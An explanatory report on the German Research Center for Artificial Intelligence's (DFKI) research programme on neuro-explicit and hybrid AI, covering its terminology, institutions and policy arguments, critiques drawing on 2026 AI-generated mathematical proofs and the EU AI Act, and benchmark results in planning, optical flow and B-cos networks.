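# DFKI's research programme on neuro-explicit and hybrid AI

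## What neuro-explicit AI is and who works on it

Neuro-explicit AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with models whose knowledge people can read or write, such as logical rules, planning models or physical equations. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) promotes this approach as a way to make AI systems more reliable and interpretable, and does part of the research, much of it in Saarbrücken. DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit public-private partnership. Its *Company Profile* lists 29 research departments, about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students, and funding from the European Union, German federal and state governments, the German Research Foundation and industry.

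### Neural and explicit models

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable connection strengths, called weights. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and changes the weights to reduce the error. Phones that group photographs by the people in them use such a network. No programmer wrote rules for telling the faces apart, and nobody can simply read such rules off the weights.

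In an explicit model, the knowledge is written down. A thermostat's rule that the heating comes on when the room falls below 19 degrees is a very small example, and the formula for a car's braking distance is another. The definition most used in Saarbrücken comes from the Research Training Group "Neuroexplicit Models of Language, Vision, and Action", a doctoral programme in which DFKI is a partner. The group's *About the RTG "Neuroexplicit Models"* defines explicit models as those that capture knowledge about a task or a domain in a form that human experts can understand or author. Because experts need only be able to understand the knowledge, rules that a computer has learned from data still count as explicit if an expert can read them.

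Explicit models are the older tradition. Symbolic AI, in which programs store knowledge as words or logical terms and draw conclusions from it, led the field in the 1960s and 1970s. But coding everything by hand was laborious, and it was impossible to foresee every case. Neural networks took over because they need no such coding. In Saarland University's *Research Training Group is forging new paths in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at the university and the training group's speaker, described how the two could be combined. In his hypothetical example, developers of a self-driving car would encode the traffic rules, the physics of braking on a wet road, the way light changes the look of objects and the usual behaviour of pedestrians before training the system on data. The example shows the division of labour that the approach rests on, in which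 people supply what they already know and the network learns the rest.

### How the labels fit together

Such combinations have several names, of which "hybrid AI" is the oldest and loosest in German usage. *Hybride KI* (Kirchner and Schmid, 2023), a briefing for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, defines the term in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, hybrid AI is machine learning combined with any knowledge that people have formalised. The briefing's example is physics-informed machine learning, which builds physical laws into the learning process. In the narrow sense, the knowledge has to be in a symbolic system that draws inferences from it. A learning system that uses equations for ocean currents is therefore hybrid only in the broad sense, because the equations represent knowledge but don't reason about it.

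Neurosymbolic AI is narrower still, because the learning part must be a neural network. Joining a logical reasoner to a support vector machine, an older and simpler method of machine learning, would give a hybrid system but not a neurosymbolic one. The Research Training Group's term, neuro-explicit, also requires a neural network, but the explicit part can be either symbolic or something else, such as a differential equation. In DFKI's neuro-mechanistic models, the explicit part describes mathematically how a system works.

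| Term | Learning part | Explicit part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid AI, broad sense | Any machine learning | Any formalised human knowledge | Physics-informed machine learning |
| Hybrid AI, narrow sense | Any machine learning | Symbols, with a program that reasons over them | A support vector machine joined to a logical reasoner |
| Neuro-explicit | Neural network | Anything people can read or write | A driving network joined to traffic rules and a braking formula |
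| Neurosymbolic | Neural network | Symbols, such as logic or a planning language | AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, with neural networks inside a tree search |
| Neuro-mechanistic | Neural network | A mathematical description of how a system works | A network that corrects a simplified equation for a chemical process |

Neurosymbolic and neuro-mechanistic models are both kinds of neuro-explicit model, and a system with rules and equations can belong to both. It is less clear whether all neuro-explicit models are also hybrid. The training group's examples of neuro-explicit models include the B-cos network, an image classifier that contains no coded facts about the world. Its designers constrained only how it computes, so that people can trace an output back to parts of the input. It would hardly count as hybrid under Kirchner and Schmid's definition, which requires human knowledge as a starting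 point alongside the data.

DFKI itself uses the term more loosely. *Neuro-Explicit Modeling*, a page from CERTAIN, DFKI's centre for trusted AI, treats hybrid, neurosymbolic and neuro-explicit as synonyms. This makes it easy to misread evidence. For example, an experiment in which a differential equation helps a network reconstruct images provides little evidence about whether logical rules will make a robot safer.

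### Three ways of building a neuro-explicit model

Classifying systems by how explicit knowledge gets into them is more useful for judging claims about reliability. *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes three ways: training, fusion and design. Ji-Ung Lee, a postdoctoral researcher in the training group, presents the scheme as a first attempt.

Training does not change the network's architecture. Developers give the network structured data, such as sentences with their grammatical trees, use an explicit model to add a penalty to the training error, or train the network in a simulator that obeys the laws of physics. Researchers trained a controller for the plasma in a fusion reactor this last way. The method is comparatively easy to apply to new networks, and existing tools, such as those that compress a network to run on smaller hardware, still work. But the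 result is an ordinary neural network, and training does not guarantee that it will respect a hard constraint or base its answers on the structures it met in training. An explanation of its answer may also be unfaithful to what it computed. Performance may not improve, and further training can destroy skills the network already had, so Lee advises testing model by model and task by task. A separate mathematical proof may still establish that the finished network behaves safely.

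Fusion joins separate neural and explicit parts and keeps both in the finished system. An example is Toolformer, a language model that learned to call outside programs. Kirchner and Schmid describe nested fused systems, in which one part works inside the other, and cooperative ones, in which each part's output feeds the other. Their medical example is an exoskeleton that moves a stroke patient's paralysed arm. A learned model infers the intended movement from brain and muscle signals, and rules about gaze direction and arm movement catch its false predictions.

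Fusion can guarantee only what the explicit part already guaranteed, and only if the connection between the parts preserves it. A calculator returns the right result for the sum it receives, but a language model can send it the wrong sum or misreport the answer. The guarantee extends to the whole system's behaviour only where the explicit part makes the final decision, as when a rule can block any command that exceeds a speed limit, and even then it covers only what the rule covers. Fusion is also difficult in practice because no standard interface exists for connecting the parts, and joint training can become unstable when they conflict.

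In the third method, design, engineers invent an architecture that is neuro-explicit from the start, such as the B-cos network. Design can guarantee only the property that the engineers built in, which for a B-cos network is a faithful account of how each part of the input contributed to the output. A B-cos network can still misclassify a wolf as a dog, and it will faithfully show which pixels led to the error. Lee adds that several desirable properties may conflict within one architecture, and that a specialised design can fail outside its purpose. For example, basic state-space models process long sequences efficiently but are poor at copying and at recalling associated items.

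The three methods can overlap. Researchers have since found ways to convert an already trained network into a B-cos network, which adds an element of design to a model that began as purely neural. The label "neuro-explicit" is therefore very little help in judging whether a particular system is safe. That requires knowing which explicit part remains in the finished system and what it controls.

### DFKI's department and its centre for trusted AI

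The DFKI department closest to the subject is Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling, which started work in Saarbrücken on January 1, 2023 under Verena Wolf, who is also professor of computer science at Saarland University. DFKI (2023) said the department aimed to combine established scientific knowledge with learning systems, especially where data are scarce, as they often are in the life sciences. It also said that neuro-mechanistic models achieve good results with moderate amounts of data, are easier to interpret and generalise better to unfamiliar inputs. The department was then less than two weeks old, so these were reasons for founding it rather than its findings. Antonio Krüger, DFKI's chief executive, called the work a building block for hybrid AI and placed it in "the more general area of neuro-explicit AI".

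The department's group on Neuro-Explicit Sequential Decision-Making (NEXD) works largely with symbols. Its head is Timo Gros, who is also the department's deputy head, according to the department's *Publications* page. Sequential decisions are those in which each choice changes the situation for the next, as in driving or running a production line. DFKI's *Neuro-Explicit Sequential Decision-Making (NEXD)* lists two topics. The first is bringing methods from AI planning, where a program searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal, into deep learning. This produces learned policies, which choose the next action in each situation, and learned heuristics, which estimate how far a situation is from the goal to guide the search. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The group adds safety constraints, rules of the domain or a structured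 model of the surroundings so that the system spends less time on useless or dangerous trials. The group publishes at planning, AI and verification conferences and seeks applications in car manufacturing, steel production, retail and robotics.

According to DFKI's *Neuro-Mechanistic Modeling*, the department also has a responsible AI and machine ethics group that studies ethical questions in the development and use of AI.

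CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, has a wider remit. It aims to develop guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems and procedures for certifying them. Philipp Slusallek, one of its founders, said in DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023), "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics." *CERTAIN* (2025) says that such guarantees should be designed into a system from the beginning. The center is a consortium of partners that legally belongs to DFKI. It launched on September 19, 2023, with money from the European Regional Development Fund, and Kevin Baum, a computer scientist and philosopher, took over its management that December. It also offers training for people who must comply with the European Union's AI Act.

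Neuro-explicit modelling is one of CERTAIN's methods, and the centre shares some staff with the department. CERTAIN's *Meet the team behind our mission* lists Wolf and Slusallek on the advisory board, Baum on the executive board and Gros on the team. Other members work on explaining language models, causal knowledge or autonomous driving, so a result from CERTAIN is not necessarily neuro-explicit.

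### The Research Training Group

Saarland University leads the Research Training Group. *Neuroexplicit models of language, vision, and action*, the German Research Foundation's (DFG) entry for the project, lists the university as applicant and DFKI as one of four participating institutions. The others are the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. All five are on the same Saarbrücken campus.

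The foundation approved the group in May 2023 and is paying around €7.5 million over the first five years, 2023 to 2028. It funds groups of this type for nine years at most, so an extension is possible. The money supports up to 24 doctoral students at a time, for four years each. Most of them are employees of Saarland University. The group planned to admit six students in 2023, six in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Its *Principal Investigators* page now lists 23 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher and 14 principal investigators, including Wolf and Slusallek.

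The students work on language, vision, action and foundations. The work on foundations addresses the problem that motivates the programme. Researchers still have to solve the design problems of a neuro-explicit model afresh for each new task, and according to the DFG, the general principles are "not yet well understood". The group wants to find principles that apply across fields.

Its papers need careful attribution because people in Saarbrücken often hold more than one post. Wolf belongs to the university, DFKI and the training group. Bernt Schiele, a co-author of the B-cos work, is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and DFKI's partnership in the same doctoral programme does not by itself make that work a DFKI result.

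### The label in DFKI's public statements

DFKI features the term "neuro-explicit" prominently in some publications and omits it from others. In April 2026, *AI as a Transformer* (2026) presented the centre's programme for the Hannover Messe, Germany's big industrial fair, under the headings Trusted AI, Health AI and Space AI. DFKI promised verifiable, robust and certifiable systems there but did not mention neuro-explicit AI. A few months later, the term appeared near the front of DFKI's magazine *ai next*. The lead essay of *How AI orients to the real world* singled out "hybrid, neuro-explicit AI" as particularly important for Europe, and Krüger endorsed it in a separate statement.

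The same issue describes ActGPT, a robotics project in which a generative model turns an instruction into a structured task description and established control mathematics then computes a physically possible movement. This is clearly fusion under Lee's classification, though the article never uses the term. DFKI labels its trade-fair stand "Trusted AI", which describes a goal. Neuro-explicit AI is one technical means to that goal, and DFKI researchers also use it in projects that do not carry the name.

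## DFKI's argument and the objections to it

DFKI set out its case for neuro-explicit AI in a statement on the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris in February 2025. DFKI's *AI Action Summit* gives the views of four of its scientists: Antonio Krüger, Andreas Dengel, Kristian Kersting and Philipp Slusallek. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have fundamental limits that scaling will not remove. They recognise patterns and produce content very well, but they remain probabilistic and do not master "deep symbolic generalisation".
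2. Explicit knowledge and logical inference make a system's decisions self-explanatory and verifiable.
3. The European Union's AI Act demands transparency and explainability.
4. Europe should therefore build neuro-explicit AI, which can meet the Act's standards and still compete with American and Chinese systems.

The four attribute the claim about fundamental limits to "European research" but name no study. They do not define "deep symbolic generalisation", which presumably means learning a rule and applying it correctly to new combinations of symbols, as a child who understands "jump twice" and "walk" also understands "walk twice". Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that no other method would provide the same properties equally well.

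### The limits of generative models

In June 2025, four months after the summit, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues released *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, which offers some of the missing evidence. They argue that neural networks have not yet learned to combine rules systematically. All seven authors work at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and only Kersting also lists DFKI as an affiliation.

The title refers to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They held that human thought is systematic. For example, a person who sees that "A and B" implies "A" sees it whatever A and B stand for. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a model of the mind needs representations built from parts, and operations that depend on how the parts fit together. They accepted that engineers could build such a system out of a neural network, but doubted that networks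 would reliably develop these abilities on their own.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network could do so if it trained on many small invented languages. Each language has made-up words that stand for colours or for operations on them. The network sees some phrases with their translations into rows of colours and then has to translate new phrases. In one language, "fep" means that the colour before it appears twice, and "gazzer" means that it appears three times.

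Woydt and colleagues retested Lake and Baroni's trained network, running every question ten times. On its three worst languages, it answered only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the questions correctly. In the worst case it confused "fep" with "gazzer", although several examples made the meaning of "gazzer" clear. They also found that 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of operations that had already appeared in the 100,000 training languages with different words and colours. The network could therefore have done well on most of the test by memorising patterns.

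This is a good objection to Lake and Baroni, but it provides little evidence about large language models. The network was specialised and could read at most ten words and write at most eight colours. It also had to answer in one go, without checking its work, which Woydt and colleagues regard as a major weakness of the set-up. They credit reinforcement learning with breakthroughs in language models that reason step by step, and they leave open whether systematic learning could emerge from scale alone. Their paper therefore makes a weaker claim than the Paris statement, which Kersting had co-signed.

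In autumn 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, a field that depends on symbolic reasoning. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 major results that OpenAI released on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states, roughly, that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would be enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards a proof, told Aaronson that the AI had invented a completely new kind of code for it, "some crazy recursive construction". Such a construction is difficult to explain as the recall of a memorised pattern.

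On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as a question about where a certain function equals zero. The answer helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

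These proofs make it hard to argue that generative models cannot master deep symbolic generalisation. The claim was more plausible when DFKI's scientists made it. In November 2023, *Hybride KI* still listed the logical and mathematical abilities of language models as an unsolved problem, and added that further scaling would not solve the fundamental problems of large models.

A claim about consistency holds up better. Woydt and colleagues' criterion for success is that a system should consistently avoid erratic errors, which a few brilliant proofs cannot establish. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days of OpenAI's release, though they note that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, attributes the three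 withdrawals to a sign error, so a model that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture can still get a sign wrong elsewhere.

### What the proof checker contributed

Supporters of neuro-explicit AI can fairly reply that an explicit system, Lean, checked the most important of these proofs. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and people wrote its rules of inference. A language model that writes proofs for Lean to check is an example of fusion, in which separate neural and explicit parts work together. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He said companies were recognising that the key to general intelligence was to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

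A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The kernel can contain errors, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such errors in 2026. He responded by writing a new checker with a mathematical proof of its reliability.

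Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct one day after its release. Dozens of people compiled the code. Lean's kernel, Breitner's checker and several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages, then accepted the result.

Explicit checking clearly makes AI results more reliable. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. But Lean did not supply the mathematical ideas. Only 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's release had a complete certificate when Leech and colleagues wrote, so the model produced most of its proofs without one. The reply supports DFKI's claim that explicit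 parts make results verifiable, but gives little support to the claim that neural networks cannot reason with symbols.

It also works only where people can state exactly what they want. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure the statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean refers to all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A slip that made the statement too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

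Such mismatches occur in practice. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

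Most tasks outside mathematics have no such statement. Nobody can write down in logic what makes a translation good or a driver considerate. Williams raises the possibility that the new abilities do not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, we can infer little from the proofs about how reliable generative models are at everyday work. But an explicit checker would not help much with the wedding either, because it could enforce exact limits like the budget and the number of seats but could not predict whether the guests will get along.

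### Explicit parts and whole systems

The Paris statement describes the explicit side of a neuro-explicit system as "formally provable" and concludes that the system's decisions become verifiable. However, a property of one part may not hold for the whole system. If a language model passes the wrong sum to a calculator, for example, the answer can be wrong even though the calculator works correctly.

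Suppose that a self-driving car has a neural network that detects pedestrians and a written rule that makes the car brake when the network reports one. Engineers may be able to prove this statement:

- If the network reports a pedestrian, the car brakes.

People crossing the road need a different one:

- If there is a pedestrian, the car brakes.

To get from one to the other, the engineers must also show that the network reports every pedestrian, and the braking rule does not help with that. Explanations have the same gap. The log can show that the car braked because the network reported a pedestrian, but not why the network mistook a shadow for one.

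Verifiable decisions are not necessarily self-explanatory either, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. All 17 million lines are explicit, and computers have checked them, but Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Elsa Kirchner and Ute Schmid write in *Hybride KI* that symbolic rules can serve as an explanation only if they are not too complex and the reader has the necessary knowledge. Otherwise developers have to generate an explanation in ordinary language from the rules, which adds another step that can go wrong.

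Rolf Drechsler, who heads DFKI's Cyber-Physical Systems department, is more cautious than the Paris statement. In an interview with Wenke (2026) in *Erklärbare KI*, he described AI that can explain itself as one of his main research goals. He said a system would ideally make sense of the whole situation before deciding, whereas current systems decide first and then explain the decision with probabilities.

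Drechsler suggests that rules could limit what a learned model may do, much as a constitution does for people. Developers would also decide which functions take priority, since failing brakes are worse than failing navigation. This proposal is more modest and easier to defend because, unlike those of early symbolic AI, the rules do not have to foresee every case. They still have to refer to things the system can detect reliably, such as its own speed.

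### What the AI Act requires

DFKI's legal argument is partly right. The AI Act, which the European Union published in July 2024, contains several duties of transparency, and they depend on what a system does:

- Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.
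- Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

None of these articles requires logical rules or any other particular architecture. A bank could use a purely neural network to assess loan applications if it met the Act's other requirements and could give applicants a proper explanation. A neuro-explicit model might make this easier, but that is an engineering claim, which supporters would have to show by comparing such models with other ways of explaining and testing neural networks.

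CERTAIN, DFKI's centre for trusted AI, makes the related argument that the Act requires risky applications to have been "validated and certified". High-risk systems do need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. But under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers in most of the listed high-risk areas carry it out themselves, without an outside certifier.

DFKI's work on certification doesn't depend on neuro-explicit AI either. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes the institute's part in MISSION KI, a German government initiative that turns qualities such as transparency and non-discrimination into measurable test criteria. The methods will be tried out on five medical applications. CERTAIN seeks guarantees through testing tools, visualisation and human feedback as well as through a system's design. Developers can test a purely neural model in many of the same ways.

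The legal pressure is also less immediate. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, while the disclosure duties in Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026 as planned. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. Companies will therefore still have to meet most of the original requirements, but they have longer to find out which methods meet them best.

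### The €200 billion

The opening of the Paris statement lists a €200 billion investment and "a focus on neuro-explicit models" side by side among the things that position the EU as a global force in AI. A reader could easily conclude that Europe had decided to spend the money on neuro-explicit AI.

The official announcement, the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), does not support this. It refers to trustworthy AI but never to neuro-explicit, neurosymbolic or hybrid models. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission said these would specialise in training "the most complex, very large, AI models".

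The best-defined part of the plan was thus an investment in scale, the approach whose limits the four scientists had criticised. Researchers could also use the gigafactories to train the neural part of a neuro-explicit model, so the investment does not conflict with DFKI's programme. But DFKI had recommended the focus on neuro-explicit models, and the Commission had not announced it as policy.

### Difficulties that supporters admit

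Researchers who favour the approach acknowledge its practical problems. According to the Research Training Group's project description at the DFG, developing new neuro-explicit models is "cumbersome" for lack of settled design principles, and getting a model right takes extensive experimentation. The group also acknowledges there that neural models greatly outperform purely explicit ones in accuracy and scalability. Adding explicit knowledge therefore has to preserve those strengths, or users will get better explanations but worse results.

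*Hybride KI* adds that developers lack guidelines for combining different kinds of AI, and that researchers do not agree on a theory of logical inference. Building a hybrid system also requires people who know the subject and people who know the technology. A hospital that wants rules about tumour tissue needs pathologists to help write or correct them.

Kirchner and Schmid also report a lack of benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. This matters because DFKI's central claims are comparative. To show that a neuro-explicit model is more robust than a neural one, researchers must test both fairly on the same task. Without shared tests, each group can choose a task that suits its own design.

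Poor transfer between domains may be the most serious commercial difficulty. Kirchner and Schmid note that hybrid systems often cannot be moved to another field, whereas developers can adapt a large neural model to many tasks. Rules about the arrangement of tissue in a scan are useless for checking welds in a car factory, so developers have to redo much of the work. The extra work may be justified for a medical device or a robot that works beside people, where an error can injure someone. It is harder to justify for the many everyday tasks that a general model already does well enough.

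## Benchmark experiments on generalisation and interpretability

Researchers in Saarbrücken have compared neuro-explicit models with other methods in planning, motion analysis and image recognition. Only the planning papers list DFKI as an affiliation. The motion study comes from Saarland University, and most of the work on interpretable vision comes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

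### Planning policies for larger problems

In AI planning, an explicit model describes which actions are possible and what each one changes. A domain, such as delivering packages by truck, defines the kinds of objects and actions. An instance adds particular objects, a starting situation and a goal. A classical planner searches for a plan from scratch for each instance. The DFKI researchers instead want to train one policy per domain on small instances and have it work on large ones.

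The researchers use a graph neural network because it can handle any number of objects. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, the network represents each block as a list of numbers. If block A is on block B, the network updates each block's numbers using the other's. It repeats these updates many times, then combines the lists to estimate the cost of reaching the goal, using the same calculation for 5 blocks as for 50.

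For training, a planner computes lowest-cost plans for small instances, and the network learns to predict the remaining cost from each state. After training, the policy compares all the states it could reach with one action and selects the one with the lowest predicted cost. The system still uses the planning model to determine which actions are possible, but selects among them using the network's predictions.

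Each pass through the training data produces a slightly different policy, so researchers have to select one. They usually test the policies on a fixed set of instances somewhat larger than those used in training, but this set can't distinguish between policies that solve all of it. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed set with "dynamic validation". Their program generates ten instances with one object more than the largest training instance, then ten with two more, and continues as long as the policy solves at least 30 per cent.

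In all nine domains, this method selected a policy that scaled further than those chosen by two older methods. In Transport, its policy handled up to 67 objects, against 37 and 23 for the others. In Blocksworld the gain was small, from 56 objects to 59. All three methods chose from the same training run, so the difference comes entirely from the selection. Validation took about eight times as long as running policies on a fixed set.

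Researchers from Saarland University, DFKI and Aalborg University left out the domain Floortile because none of their networks could solve any instance of it, and two other domains because every policy solved every instance. More importantly, all the competing policies were of the same kind, so the experiment shows how to get more out of such a policy, but not whether it beats a purely neural or purely explicit system.

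Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) include an explicit competitor in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, a follow-up from DFKI, Saarland University and CERTAIN with the same main title as the earlier paper. They trained networks to predict Q-values, each of which is the cost of taking a particular action and then following the best plan. The network can compute the Q-values of all possible actions at once, without examining every state they lead to. The older kind of policy took 4 to 18 times as long on average, depending on the type of network.

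At first, the new policies performed badly. The training plans contained only the planner's own choices, so the network never learned that other actions were worse. It gave nearly the same value to every action and often chose at random. In Blocksworld, the policy scaled to only 5 objects, although it had trained on instances with up to 16. Müller and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training error:

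Ω = Σ max(0, B − Q(s, a)), with B = h*(s) + 1

The sum covers all actions a that the planner did not choose in state s, and h*(s) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan from s. If this cost is 5, the network should give the planner's action a value of 5 and every other action at least 6. If it gives another action 5.2, the penalty is 0.8. Sometimes another action is just as good and the network learns too high a value for it, but this does little harm because the planner's action is still optimal.

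With the penalty and the best type of network, the policy scaled to 54 objects in Blocksworld, and to the test's upper limit of 100 in seven of the ten domains. Müller and colleagues then compared it with LAMA-first, a classical planner that needs no training, on problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with a limit of one minute per problem.

| Domain | Older policy | Best Q-value policy | LAMA-first |
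|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 47.8% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Childsnack | 5.6% | 54.4% | 35.2% |
| Ferry | 54.4% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Floortile | 0.0% | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Rovers | 24.4% | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Satellite | 32.2% | 66.7% | 85.6% |
| Transport | 24.4% | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Average | 27.0% | 59.7% | 54.9% |

This is good evidence that a learned policy can compete with a classical planner under a tight time limit. However, LAMA-first won clearly in Rovers and Satellite, and it works in a new domain without any preparation. The best policy also used a planning formula during training that gives a lower bound on the cost of each action. Without it, the average was 57.9 per cent, so this extra explicit knowledge helped only a little.

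### Filling gaps in optical flow

An earlier experiment included both purely explicit and purely neural competitors. Optical flow is a map of how far, and in which direction, each point moves between two images. Sometimes the movement is known at only a few points, for example from a car's laser scanner. Fischer, Peter and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroexplicit Diffusion Models for Inpainting of Optical Flow Fields*, built a model that fills in the rest. All four authors worked at Saarland University. The explicit part is the diffusion equation:

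∂u/∂t = div(D∇u)

Here u is one component of the movement, such as its horizontal part, and ∇u is how u changes from pixel to pixel. D is a two-by-two matrix that sets how easily values spread in each direction, and div gives the net flow at each point. The known values stay fixed while their influence spreads, much as heat spreads through a metal plate, until the values stop changing.

Choosing D is the difficult part. Values should spread along the edge of a moving car but not across it into the road. Older methods calculate D from the contrast in the image, which can be misleading because a painted stripe on a car door has strong contrast even though it moves with the door. Fischer and colleagues instead use a neural network to predict D from the image.

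The network builds the matrix from two strengths and one direction. A formula keeps the strengths between 0 and 1, and the second direction is always perpendicular to the first. Together with limits on the step size and on how the computer approximates the equation, these restrictions keep the calculation stable, though they don't guarantee a correct result. Letting the network freely choose one more numerical parameter reduced the error by at most 0.04 pixels and removed the guarantee of stability, so the paper advises against it.

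The researchers trained the model on FlyingThings, a set of artificial scenes, and tested it on Sintel, which comes from an animated film. The table gives the average error in pixels when 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the points were known.

| Method | Type | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-enhancing diffusion | Explicit | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| AMLE | Explicit | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Laplace-Beltrami | Explicit | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
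| FlowNetS | Neural | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| WGAIN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) | Neural | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Probabilistic diffusion | Neural | 2.39 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Fischer and colleagues' model | Neuro-explicit | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Averaged over the three densities, the neuro-explicit model's error was 11 to 27 per cent below those of the explicit methods, 47 per cent below the GAN's and 42 per cent below that of probabilistic diffusion, which generates images from noise. The average reduction against diffusion was high largely because it reached 70 per cent in the hardest setting, with 1 per cent of the points known. With more points, it was 27 to 30 per cent. The model's error was also about 30 per cent below that of FlowNetS, a simpler network, on average.

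With only 194 training examples, the model did nearly as well as with the full set and still beat all the competitors. This supports the claim that explicit knowledge can replace some training data, at least where a good equation exists. But it is an early demonstration, and the neural competitors date from 2015 to 2022. The authors planned to build their method into a complete system for estimating optical flow.

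On KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, the neuro-explicit model's advantage over neural methods grew, but the model did barely better than explicit ones. With 10 per cent of the points known, the model and the purely explicit Laplace-Beltrami method both had an error of 0.23 pixels, against 4.96 for FlowNetS. With 1 per cent known, both had an error of 1.07 pixels, though the neuro-explicit model produced slightly fewer large errors (0.87 per cent of points, against 0.94). Most of the robustness on these scenes therefore came from the equation, with little added by the learned part.

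### B-cos networks

Interpretability needs different tests, because a model can be accurate without anyone knowing why. Most explanation methods analyse a network after training, whereas a B-cos network has the explanation built into its design. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and CISPA, introduced this design in *B-cos Networks* (2022).

An ordinary network consists largely of linear units. Each one multiplies the length of its input x by the length of its weights w and by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A B-cos unit computes this instead:

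B-cos(x; w) = ‖ŵ‖ ‖x‖ |c(x, ŵ)|ᴮ × sgn(c(x, ŵ))

The symbol ŵ stands for the weights scaled to length 1, c is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and sgn keeps the sign of c. For an input of length 2, weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, a linear unit gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, while a B-cos unit with B = 2 gives 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the input and the weights point the same way, both units give 2. The B-cos unit thus weakens poor matches, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the input, such as the shape of a wheel.

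For any given image, the whole network also reduces to a single matrix multiplied by the input, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the output. To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured whether the explanation for each class pointed to the right image. The scores were close to the maximum and higher than those of all the after-the-fact methods they tried. The grids contained only images that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence, so the test provides less evidence about explanations for doubtful cases.

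The accuracy of four converted networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, changed only slightly, by between +0.6 and −1.9 percentage points, and longer training closed the accuracy gap for one of them. Computing time rose by up to 60 per cent. A later paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extended the method to vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

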